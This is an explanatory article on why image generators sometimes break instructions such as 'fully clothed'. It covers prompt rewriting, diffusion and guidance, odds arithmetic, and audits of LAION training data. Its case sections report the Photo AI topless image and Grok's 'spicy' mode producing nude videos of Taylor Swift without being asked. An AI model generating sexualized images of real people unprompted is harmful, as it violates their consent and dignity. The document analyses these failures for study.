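# When Training-Data Associations Override Instructions in Image Generation

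## How an image generator takes instructions

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning system that produces pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, from which it learns what things look like and what tends to appear with them, such as bare skin on beaches or lamps on desks. The term "association" refers to both the pattern in the training data and the matching tendency in the model. Associations make the pictures plausible by filling in details the prompt leaves out, but they can also conflict with a constraint, which is an instruction that excludes something from the output, such as "fully clothed" or "no people". The excluded thing sometimes appears anyway.

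According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone, so a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 4 million failures a week. Training-data associations need not cause all of them, because a deployed generator is a chain of components, and a constraint can be lost at several points before it reaches the image model.

### From the request to the prompt

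Suppose that a travel publisher rents an image model and builds an illustration tool on it. The publisher is the operator, the company or developer that deploys a model and sets its standing instructions; here they require that people in the pictures wear ordinary clothes. An editor who types a request into the tool is the user. The editor types "a woman reading on a beach, fully clothed". (When a member of the public types the same words into ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the operator and the maker of the model.)

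In many current systems these words go first to a language model, which writes a new prompt for the image model. The language model also receives the operator's standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes every request. OpenAI's documentation for developers gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the request had left ambiguous, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. Google's *Omit content using a negative prompt*, a guide to the company's older Imagen models, lists a similar rewriting step that was on by default but that operators could switch off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes a step that customers could neither disable nor customise, used on the company's cloud service with DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI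 model that Microsoft retired in March 2026. A language model applied a safety and quality message to every prompt. It turned a request for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline into a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier.

Rewriting the prompt could make the editor's constraint easier to follow, or it could remove it. A new prompt that puts the woman in linen trousers and a long-sleeved shirt gives the image model something definite to depict. But if the new prompt expands on the sunlight and the waves and leaves out the clothes, the constraint is gone, and the picture is not evidence of how the image model treats constraints. OpenAI returns the revised prompt along with the image, so developers can check whether the rewrite kept the constraint.

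### From the prompt to the picture

The next component is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that steer the generator. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model from 2022, took its encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists more similar when the caption belongs to the picture and less similar when it does not. Stable Diffusion and many versions of CLIP learned from LAION, a family of public datasets of image links and captions (LAION-400M, LAION-5B). LAION's makers used CLIP to discard pairs whose caption and picture did not seem to match. Encoders have since grown larger. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) traces the change from CLIP to T5, a larger text model, in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and then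 to a full language model in Qwen-Image.

The picture itself usually comes from a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. To train one, developers take a captioned picture and mix in a known amount of noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the error smaller, and repeats this over a vast number of pictures and at every level of noise from faint grain to pure static. (Some newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 among them, predict a direction from noise towards image instead, which makes no difference to what follows.)

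To generate an image, the system uses this skill repeatedly. It starts with pure static, the network predicts which part is noise, the system subtracts some of that noise, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 of these steps per image. Like related models, it works on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. At every step, layers called cross-attention link each word of the prompt to regions of the emerging picture. When Ban and colleagues mapped these links for a picture of a woman with glasses, they found that the word "glasses" was linked to her head within the first four steps, so the prompt affects the layout while the picture is still mostly noise.

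This training optimises only for a match with the captioned data. A caption such as "woman reading on a beach" leaves out her clothes, the weather and the colour of the towel, yet the photograph shows all of them. The network lowers its error by predicting what such photographs tend to contain where the caption gives no detail. During generation, it likewise fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with what usually accompanied such captions. The model's prior is what it would tend to generate before an instruction has any effect. Ban and colleagues picture this as a landscape in which images that are likely given the training data lie low and unlikely ones lie high, so the model tends to move downhill. They use the landscape as an explanation and did not measure it, but it shows why a constraint has to push the image somewhere it would not otherwise go.

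Basic diffusion training also treats a constraint like any other part of the caption. "Fully clothed" shifts the network's prediction in the same way "beach" does, and the size of the shift depends on what the training images with similar words in their captions showed. Developers often train the model further on human preferences, which can reward following the prompt more directly.

During training, developers replace some captions with empty text so that the network also learns to predict noise for pictures in general. To generate a picture, the system can then run the network twice at each step, once with the editor's beach prompt and once with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance is a sampling method that exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which pulls the picture closer to the prompt. The guidance scale, w, sets the strength of the exaggeration, and w = 1 means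 none. A negative prompt is a separate text field that names unwanted content, and its text replaces the empty prompt. If the field contains "bare skin", the system steers away from its own prediction for bare skin.

Guidance doubles the computation in every step, and the fastest models don't use it. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025), a paper on negative prompts in such models, names FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which their developers trained to finish an image in eight steps or fewer. These models normally run only with the user's prompt, so they have no empty prompt for a negative prompt to replace in the usual way.

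A finished picture may still not reach the editor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check on the request before generation and a monitor that examines all text and images going into the image model, then checks the finished image. This last check can withhold a picture but does not repair it. A developer who posted *API Issue* on OpenAI's forum had asked for six images and received only an error message, which gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". Filters of this kind check for breaches of the company's policy, so they would probably pass a picture of the woman in a swimsuit even though it would break the editor's constraint.

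### Diffusion models and multimodal language models

*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) calls diffusion the dominant approach to generating images from text. The main alternative is autoregressive generation, in which a model produces an image one discrete piece, or token, at a time, much as a language model produces words. The first DALL-E worked this way in 2021. Both approaches now rely on transformers, the type of network behind language models, according to *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026). In Stable Diffusion 3, words and image regions pass through the same attention layers.

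Other recent systems generate images inside a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) sorts these systems by how closely they integrate text and image generation. Chameleon and Janus-Pro produce text and image tokens in a single stream. Transfusion and BAGEL use one transformer for both text and images, but generate the images by diffusion or a closely related method. BLIP3-o connects a language model to a separate image module, and in designs like this the training signal from the images cannot pass all the way back through the system.

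A language model may process a constraint such as "fully clothed" correctly but still have little influence on the picture if it is only loosely connected to the image generator. *Mural* (2026) argues that most existing generators use a language model mainly to encode the prompt, which limits how much its knowledge and reasoning shape the image.

Companies have only partly disclosed how the leading commercial systems work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as native to GPT-4o, the company's multimodal model at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI declined to say whether the successor, Images 2.0, used diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. The article describes a system that plans the composition before it generates anything. OpenAI nonetheless treats the general model and the image model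 as distinct in its developer interface, where a general model such as GPT-6 Astra calls a named image model and passes it a revised prompt. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes Nano Banana as the native image generation of the company's Gemini models.

### Where a constraint can enter

The publisher and its editor have several channels for the same wish, and only some of them lead to the image model.

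| Channel | Who controls it | Does it reach the image model? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the prompt | User | Yes, through the text encoder, unless a rewriting step drops or changes it |
| Negative-prompt field | User or operator | Yes, in place of the empty prompt, if the system has the field and runs classifier-free guidance |
| System prompt | Operator | With a separate image model, only as words that the language model copies into the new prompt; in a single multimodal model, it can act on the image directly |
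| Rewriting rules | Operator or the model's maker | Only through the wording of the new prompt |
| Safety settings and filters | Operator or the model's maker | Generally no; filters stop a request beforehand or withhold the picture afterwards |

Neither OpenAI nor Google offers a negative-prompt field in its current main image models. OpenAI's image tool has settings for size, quality, file format, compression, background and whether to generate or edit, but none for unwanted content. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide for developers ahead of Imagen's shutdown in August 2026, lists negative prompts as "Not supported" in the Gemini models and describes them as a legacy feature that Google had already dropped in a late version of Imagen 3. According to the same guide, the Gemini image models also lack Imagen's setting for excluding all people and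 faces, so an operator who wants empty streets now has to ask for them in words. Open diffusion models that run with guidance, such as the standard versions of Stable Diffusion, still accept negative prompts. Bowers, in *How do I write a good negative prompt?*, a help page from the advertising-software company Pencil, also reports that some image models still accepted them in early 2026.

Users of the leading products therefore express most constraints in ordinary wording. They can describe what should be there, as in "fully clothed", or use a negated prompt, such as "a desk without a lamp", which names the thing that should be absent. Google's Imagen guide warned against negated prompts because the model might treat "people" in "a rainy city street at night with no people" as something to include. The guide recommended moving the word to the negative-prompt field.

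Gemini has no negative-prompt field, and Google's *Gemini image generation best practices* tells developers to describe what they want rather than what they don't want. Instead of "no cars", it suggests describing an empty, deserted street "with no signs of traffic", which is itself partly a negation. One of Google's own sample prompts for Nano Banana Pro ends with "No text", and Bowers recommends this kind of wording for models without a negative-prompt field. None of these pages gives a success rate for positive or negative wording.

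## What it means for a learned tendency to override an instruction

In 2023 the photography journalist Hannah Rooke uploaded 30 pictures of herself to Photo AI, a service that generates photographs of its customers. She was clothed in all of them, and most showed only her face. She asked for photographs of herself in a blue yoga outfit in front of the Taj Mahal. In Digital Camera World's *We need to address AI's obsession with boobs*, she wrote that she had chosen settings she hoped would give tame pictures, but one of the results showed her topless.

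The magazine asked Photo AI's founder, Pieter Levels, how this happened. He replied that the service checks all uploads for nudity, deletes any it finds, and bans prompts containing words such as "nude", "naked" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). A Google tool also checks for nudity. It missed this picture because it "is not perfect and AI can be unpredictable", he wrote, and Photo AI had since banned more prompts. These measures restrict what customers can upload, type and see, but none of them instructs the image model. A ban that only looks for the word would also reject a request for someone "not naked".

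The article describes Rooke's request as a text prompt that "specified no nudity", which could mean that the prompt forbade nudity or that it never mentioned it. If the prompt forbade nudity, the picture violated that constraint. If the prompt never mentioned it, the model filled in a detail that Rooke had left open, and an explicit constraint might have prevented it.

It seems more likely that Rooke gave no instruction about nudity. She used a feature called Photoshoot Design, which her review, Digital Camera World's *Photo AI is awful and it won't replace photographers*, describes as letting customers choose the type of shot, body type, outfit, location, time of day, lighting, expression and age. She mentions no option for excluding anything. But Photo AI may have added words to the prompt that customers did not see. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Pieter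 Levels*, Levels said that everyone who runs an AI image startup needs to "prompt out the naked stuff". If he was already doing this in 2023, the picture broke the operator's constraint even though Rooke had never mentioned nudity.

The outfit makes the case even less clear. A yoga outfit normally includes a top, so "a blue yoga outfit" could count as a constraint, as "fully clothed" does. Rooke doesn't say whether the woman in the picture wore blue leggings. If she did, the model drew half of the requested outfit. A description is a constraint only to the extent that an ordinary reading of it rules something out, so "a blue yoga outfit" is a weaker constraint than "fully clothed".

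An override is an output that breaks a constraint the model received and could have met, and matches a learned association instead. A constraint counts as received if its words reached the image model and the text encoder preserved what they exclude. If a prompt doesn't mention clothing and the model produces a topless picture, the result is unwelcome, but it reflects the model's default rather than an override.

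### Three senses of "prior"

A common explanation for such failures is that the model's prior was stronger than the instruction. "Prior" can mean three different things, and a model's prior can be strong in one sense and weak in another.

The unconditional prior is the distribution of images the model produces with an empty prompt. It covers landscapes, product photographs and everything else in the training data, so nudity may be rare in it even if the model often adds nudity to pictures of women. Classifier-free guidance uses this distribution as its baseline.

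The default rate is how often an attribute appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. To measure it, a tester could generate a thousand pictures of "a woman reading on a beach" and count those that show nudity. The result applies only to that prompt, and "a woman reading in a library" would probably give a lower rate. Default rates can be high in real products. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* reports that 16 of the 100 portraits one journalist got from the Lensa app were topless. Used alone, "prior" means the default rate.

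People also use "prior" for a model's stored knowledge of how the world usually is. A language model can probably answer correctly that visitors to the Taj Mahal wear clothes. An image model's default rate may differ, because it depends on the pictures in its training data rather than on how visitors dress. A model trained on many pictures of nude women and few of tourists could draw the building accurately but the visitor nude. Better knowledge of the world therefore doesn't guarantee a better default rate, particularly when the language model and the image model are separate.

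### Why the same instruction fails more often against a stronger association

The default rate still matters after someone adds an instruction. Suppose, in an invented example, that "fully clothed" cuts the odds of nudity (the ratio of pictures with nudity to pictures without it) to a tenth. If the default rate is 1 in 20, the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:190, or one picture in 191. If the default rate is 1 in 2, they fall from 1:1 to 1:10, or one picture in 11.

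| Default rate | Odds of nudity without the instruction | Odds with the instruction | Failure rate | Failures in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 190 | about 0.5% | about 520 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | about 9% | about 9,100 |

If a model adds an unwanted feature to 1 in 20 images by default, an instruction that divides the odds of that feature by ten lowers the failure rate to about 0.5%. If the default rate is 1 in 2, the same instruction lowers the failure rate only to about 9%, so a default rate ten times as high produces about 17 times as many failures. To reach 0.5% from a default rate of 1 in 2, an instruction would have to divide the odds by about 190. In general, if the default rate is p and the instruction divides the odds by k, the failure rate is p / (p + k(1 − p)).

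The reason for working with odds is Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Imagine a generator that has learned its captioned pictures perfectly and runs without guidance. It produces each kind of picture as often as that kind accompanied the caption. Among the training pictures of women on beaches, suppose that the words "fully clothed" appear in captions of clothed women ten times as often as in captions of nude women. (They might appear with nude women at all because captions from the web are often wrong.) Adding the words to the prompt then divides the odds of nudity by exactly ten:

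odds of nudity with the instruction = odds without it × (share of nude pictures with "fully clothed" in the caption ÷ share of clothed pictures with it)

In such a generator, the instruction serves as evidence about which picture goes with the caption. A human illustrator would treat it as a rule and paint the woman clothed every time, however many nudes they had seen. The failures in the example come from the default rate, which the instruction reduces but cannot bring to zero. The instruction is equally strong in both cases, and it affects the output in both.

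Guidance and training on human preferences can make real models follow an instruction more closely than in this example. The same instruction may also cut the odds by different factors in different scenes. The example shows only that a stronger association is enough to cause more failures, even if the instruction works equally well in every scene.

### The argument in five premises

To show that an association has overridden an instruction, one has to establish five things:

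1. The training data contain the association.
2. The model learned it.
3. The constraint registered.
4. The model could have met the constraint.
5. The output breaks the constraint in the direction of the association, and does so more often than a suitable control.

Researchers can examine LAION because it is public, but a product may depend on pictures that someone added later. Levels told Fridman that Stable Diffusion by itself produced mangled faces, so he looked at versions that other people had trained further for realism, which he said "were all trained on porn in the beginning". If Photo AI ran on one of them, an audit of LAION would miss the most relevant pictures. A customer's uploads can matter too. *Avatars Gone Wild* describes a test of Lensa in which 15 ordinary photos of an actor gave harmless results, but adding five faked topless ones gave 11 topless images in 100. Rooke uploaded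 no such pictures. Testing this premise requires counting how often the attribute appears with and without the prompt's words in every dataset the model trained on.

The model may have learned the association more weakly or more strongly than it appears in the data, because developers filter pictures, rewrite captions and train models further, and each step can change its strength. The direct evidence of what the model learned is its default rate over many images, which a single topless image can't establish. Comparing the model with one that differs only in lacking the suspect pictures would show whether those pictures are the cause.

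Output filters also hide part of the evidence. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a filter misses one nude picture in 20. Then for every nude picture that reaches a customer, the model has generated 20 on average. Rooke's picture got past such a filter, so it is stronger evidence of a tendency than it would be if Photo AI showed customers everything. How much stronger depends on the filter's miss rate, which Levels did not give.

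The constraint may never have registered, in which case the association has no instruction to override. A rewriting step may have dropped it, or the text encoder may have treated "no people" much like "people", a problem that researchers have measured with negation benchmarks. A tester can check the revised prompt, if the system returns it, and then generate images with and without the constraint. If the unwanted attribute appears clearly less often with the constraint, the words have some effect. If it appears just as often or more often, even in scenes only weakly associated with it, the constraint probably hasn't registered.

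The model may also be unable to draw what the constraint requires. A version trained heavily on nude bodies, for example, might have become worse at drawing clothes. A single success rules out complete inability, and Rooke complained of only one topless picture in her set, so Photo AI could evidently draw her dressed. But a model that can draw a clothed woman standing in front of a building may not be able to draw one climbing out of a pool. To test this fairly, a researcher would keep the scene the same, describe the wanted result in several ways, and check whether any output satisfies the constraint.

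The last premise needs a control because image models make many mistakes that have nothing to do with associations. If 9% of the beach pictures show nudity despite the words "fully clothed", those words may fail 9% of the time in any setting. Generating the same woman in a library with the same instruction would test this. Another control is to reverse the instruction and ask for a swimsuit on the same beach. If the woman appears in a coat, the error goes against the association, so the rate of such errors gives some idea of how often the model gets clothing wrong for other reasons.

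The most informative experiment tests both scenes with and without the constraint. In the invented example, the instruction cuts the odds tenfold at either default rate, so the default rates explain the whole difference in failures. If the instruction instead lowered nudity on the beach only from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3, which halves the odds, but still cut the odds tenfold in the library, the instruction itself would be less effective on the beach. Both results would support an override. Lowering the default rate would help in the first case, but in the second the developer would also need to find out why the instruction has less effect on the beach.

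Such experiments need more pictures than a casual tester usually generates. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing 100 clean pictures in a row, so 100 successes cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 successes in a row, and that rate would still mean about 500 failures in 100,000 pictures.

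By these standards, the Taj Mahal picture has not been established as an override. Nobody has shown that the prompt ruled out nudity, and there is no failure rate to compare with a control. Levels's account does make the association plausible, and the other pictures in the set suggest that the model could draw Rooke clothed.

### Hard cases

Levels showed Fridman a generated picture of a cat without a nose. Almost every cat in the training photographs must have had a nose, so the error goes against the learned association. It is better called a random error than an override, even if the prompt had asked for "no missing features". If a model distorts every face it draws, as Levels found Stable Diffusion often did, a request for an undistorted face fails because the model lacks the ability. Ability is a matter of degree. In borderline cases, such as a model that succeeds once in a thousand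 attempts, a report of an override should give the success rate and not just state that the model "can" follow the instruction.

Two instructions can also conflict, so that any picture breaks one of them. Suppose the travel publisher's standing instructions require ordinary clothes and an editor asks for a woman in a bikini. If the bikini appears, the editor's request is enough to explain it. To find out whether the association contributed, the publisher could reverse the conflict by requiring swimwear in the standing instructions and having the editor ask for a winter coat. If the pictures match the editor's requests both times, the system probably gives user requests priority. If both pictures show swimwear, the association is a more likely explanation.

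An association is even harder to detect when the user wants the forbidden content. In late 2025 X added an image editor that runs on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Virginia's complaint as described in Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). A Reuters investigation, carried in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, describes a user who asked Grok to alter a woman's clothes. Grok put her in a T-shirt and shorts, and the user then asked for "a very clear micro bikini". Reuters couldn't establish whether Grok complied. If it did, the picture may have broken the operator's rules. But the request and any association between women and bare skin would both have made such a picture more likely, so the picture alone could not show that the association made a difference.

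Sometimes the operator provides a setting that invites the content. In August 2025, Jess Weatherbed tested Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, for The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes*. She typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and received more than 30 still images, several showing Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed picked one with a silver skirt and a halter top and turned it into a video using "spicy", one of four presets. The generated video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong.

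The still images came from a prompt that didn't mention clothes, so the revealing outfits were defaults. The video is different because Weatherbed selected the "spicy" preset. She told BBC News, for *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, that this was all she had done and that she had "in no way" asked the system to undress Swift. But PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) quotes a since-deleted post in which an xAI employee wrote that the videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity". Weatherbed had therefore used a setting that could produce nudity, though she had neither asked for nudity in words nor excluded it.

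xAI did have a policy against such videos. It prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and Weatherbed got only blank squares when she asked the image generator for nude pictures. However, a policy for users is not an instruction to the video model, and the blank squares may have come from a filter on still images. When she applied "spicy" to pictures of children, it added only generic movement, so xAI evidently had some means of limiting what the preset did. The reports contain no evidence that the video model had received a comparable constraint for real adults.

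The first-hand evidence comes from a few tests. Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) recounts Weatherbed's test without adding one of its own, and the BBC could not verify the videos. The BBC notes that Gizmodo, another technology site, reported similarly explicit videos of famous women, along with some that were blurry or blocked. The "Spicy" setting did not always produce nudity. In some of Weatherbed's videos, Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes. A learned association might explain why an ambiguous setting so often resulted in undressing. Applying the same preset to comparable pictures of men and women would help test this, but only for the default under that setting.

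Clare McGlynn, a law professor, told the BBC that the videos reflected both the bias of much AI technology and a deliberate choice by the company. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports the allegation of intent in its headline. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately circumvented its safeguards, according to Popular AI, and the cases remain unresolved. Neither the states' claim that the operator designed the system to produce nudity nor X's claim that users sought forbidden content requires a learned association to have overridden a constraint.

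Musk later wrote, in January 2026, that with adult content enabled, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. If the video model received this rule and could follow it, but still undressed real women more often than expected from a suitable control, that would be evidence of an override.

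## What audits of the LAION training data found

The German non-profit LAION published its datasets of image links and captions in 2021 and 2022. Stable Diffusion was built on LAION-5B, and so, in part, was the image generator Midjourney, according to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*. Several research groups have since examined the captions, faces and search results, but they have not examined how people in beach pictures are dressed.

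### How LAION built the datasets

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the team searched the archive for images with alt text, a description that website owners can attach to a picture for screen readers and for browsers that fail to load it. They downloaded the pictures and dropped image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or very small image files. They then used CLIP to score how well each remaining picture matched its text, and kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, including 2.32 billion with English captions, a subset called LAION-2B-en. The earlier LAION-400M, with about 414 million pairs, had a stricter cut-off of 0.3.

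The resulting dataset was too large for anyone to look through. Buschek and Thorp calculate that one person working normal weeks would need 781 years to view every image for one second. Raising the cut-off score by just 0.01 would have removed 937 million image-text pairs, about 16% of the total.

A pornographic picture with an accurate caption easily passes the CLIP filter. To detect sexual content, LAION used a separate classifier, which flagged 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million. LAION tagged these images but left them in the dataset so that users could decide whether to remove them. The developers of the first public Stable Diffusion kept them, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). That model therefore trained on a large amount of sexual imagery, but we can't tell from the total which captions came with it.

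### Captions written for shoppers and search engines

Buschek and Thorp give the example of a picture with the alt text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". The text consists of a name for a pair of sunglasses and the brand that sells them, and "swimwear" appears because it is part of the brand's name. There is no description of a person, a place or what anyone is wearing. A model that trains on this image and its text learns to connect "swimwear" with whatever the photograph shows.

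Listings like this are common. About 140 million pairs in LAION-5B, or 2.4%, come from the shopping platform Shopify, where sellers often write alt text to rank higher in Google's results. Another 155 million come from Pinterest, which shows alt text to users as captions. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that alt text can be search-engine spam or an incoherent list of keywords.

This matters for constraints because sellers describe what they want shoppers to find. A shop that sells linen trousers has little reason to add "fully clothed" to a caption that says "linen trousers". If "fully clothed" is rare in captions of clothed people, or appears mostly on pages that contrast clothed with nude pictures, a model has little chance to learn that the phrase rules out nudity. The audits did not look at this phrase, but researchers could use LAION to measure the real ratio and replace the invented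 tenfold one.

### What searches for women returned

LAION offered a website where anyone could search LAION-400M. For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched it in September 2021 for ordinary words with some connection to women, such as "aunty", "Latina" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). All of these searches returned pictures from pornographic websites, as did searches for "big" and "small".

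The search engine ranked pictures with CLIP and did not require the word to appear in the caption. A search for "an armchair that looks like an apple" finds a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair". The results therefore show which pictures CLIP places closest to a word, and the first page can be full of pornography even if very few pornographic pictures have that word in their captions. LAION estimated that less than 1% of LAION-400M was unsafe for work, but 1% would be 4 million pictures. The same limitation applies to Schramowski and colleagues' search of LAION-2B-en for "japanese body", in which 90 of the 100 nearest images showed explicit nudity. Such results are still relevant to Stable Diffusion because its text encoder also came from CLIP, though not necessarily from the same version. If CLIP places "aunty" close to pornography, a prompt with that word might carry the association into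 the generator.

Birhane and colleagues recognised that the search engine might be responsible, so they also counted captions. They selected every pair whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina", and checked whether the caption or web address contained any of seven words, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with a listed word | Of these, pairs that LAION had marked "NSFW" |
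|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |

Birhane and colleagues took the low numbers in the last column as a sign that LAION's labels were unreliable, but the word list could also be the cause. "Hot" can describe weather or food, and if the check matched parts of words, it would also have counted every "photo" and "hotel". The paper gives no rate for captions in general or for comparable words about men, so it is unclear how far above normal 34% is. The count supports the search results to some extent, since words such as "porn" are hard to read innocently, but it doesn't show what share of the pictures were pornographic.

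### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

LAION-5B was more than ten times as large as its predecessor, LAION-400M, and some developers hoped that caption errors would average out at that scale. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the captions had become better or worse. The researchers ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en through pysentimiento, a language tool whose hate-speech classifier detects misogyny and racism. It gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, of targeting a particular person or group, and of being aggressive. The researchers counted a caption if any of the three exceeded 50%.

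The rate rose from 0.298% in LAION-400M to 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. The paper reports a more cautious figure of about 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. The absolute change is small, from about 3.0 captions in a thousand to 3.4, but the higher rate amounts to roughly 8 million captions in LAION-2B-en. The researchers suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded, and that the looser CLIP cut-off may have contributed.

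Birhane and colleagues also checked whether LAION's classifier for sexual images would remove these captions. The language tool rated about 6% of the captions on flagged pictures as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those on unflagged pictures. But the classifier flags so few pictures that the unflagged ones would still account for more than half of the hateful captions. Reading through the unflagged pairs, they found captions about sexual violence against women next to inoffensive pictures, which a filter that examines only the picture will not catch.

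These pairs are harmful, but they probably don't cause bare skin to appear in images generated from innocent prompts. A sexual caption on an ordinary photograph trains a generator to draw ordinary photographs for sexual prompts. For the woman on the beach, the relevant pairs have harmless captions and revealing pictures, so an audit of captions alone can't find them. The language tool also measures hostility rather than nudity. One caption that it rated 90% likely to be hateful was a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants.

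### Whose faces are in the data

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) used the cleaned version of the dataset to estimate the demographics of the people in its images. They sampled about a million links, of which only 46% still led to the right image, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. They then used two programs to estimate each person's gender, age and race. By both estimates, men outnumbered women, White people made up 50–60% of the faces, and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented. The estimated male share was 57–61% with one program and more than 70% with the other, a gap much wider than the sampling error of about half a percentage point.

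Women in the data were also younger than men. One program found more women under 30 than expected, and the other found more under 40. The researchers measured such links on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two attributes occur together as often as chance predicts. The link between being a woman and being in one's twenties scored 0.35. A third program, which classified facial expressions, linked women with happiness (0.19) and men with anger (0.42), but it correctly classifies only about two-thirds of the faces in its own test set.

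Men are the majority in the data, so an excess of women cannot explain sexualized output. The association depends on what share of the pictures of women are revealing, which can be high even when women are a minority. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did not measure that share. They looked only at faces and discarded those less than 48 pixels wide or high, so they would not have counted a distant sunbather.

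### What the CLIP filter keeps

Some of the imbalance could come from the filter rather than the web. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP scored it 0.28 with a caption that called it a portrait of an astronaut, and 0.31 with one that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit". LAION-400M's cut-off was 0.3, so the filter would have removed the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. The researchers wrote both captions, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

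Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the filter's effect on a larger scale. LAION had not published the pairs it rejected, so they used CommonPool, a similar collection drawn from Common Crawl by the DataComp research project. They applied CLIP to 12.8 million pairs, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and compared those with the full set.

Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The filter removed pictures of older women most often, keeping 20–24% of those of women between 40 and 69, depending on the age group, and 28% of those of men the same age. It was also less likely to keep captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" than those with most other words for identity. It was more likely to keep captions that paired women with "queen" or "girl" and men with "technology"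 or "career". Hong and colleagues note that these differences may have causes other than CLIP's biases. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text.

Their check of adult websites comes closest to the pairs that matter for the beach example. DataComp had already tried to remove unsafe pictures and text before CLIP was applied. Even so, in a sample of about 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from websites in a category for pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. The researchers read the captions and judged 211 to be sexually explicit. CLIP kept 11 of those 211 pairs (about 5%), compared with 1,038 of all 4,104 (about 25%). Nearly all the pairs it kept from these sites therefore had captions that the researchers had not judged explicit.

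This pattern would be expected if filtering removed sexual words more thoroughly than sexual pictures. But Hong and colleagues examined only English captions, so testing this explanation would require looking at the 1,038 pictures, which may have been harmless.

### The missing count for beaches

None of these audits counted how often images whose captions mention beaches or swimwear contain nudity. As far as the training data are concerned, the claim that image generators learned to associate beaches with nudity is therefore an inference.

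The inference is stronger for bare skin than for nudity. People on beaches often wear swimwear, and shops photograph swimwear on models, so photographs with beach or swimwear captions almost certainly show more skin than photographs of libraries. That is enough to create a conflict with "fully clothed". Everyday experience is a poor guide to whether beach captions also come with nudity more often than other captions do.

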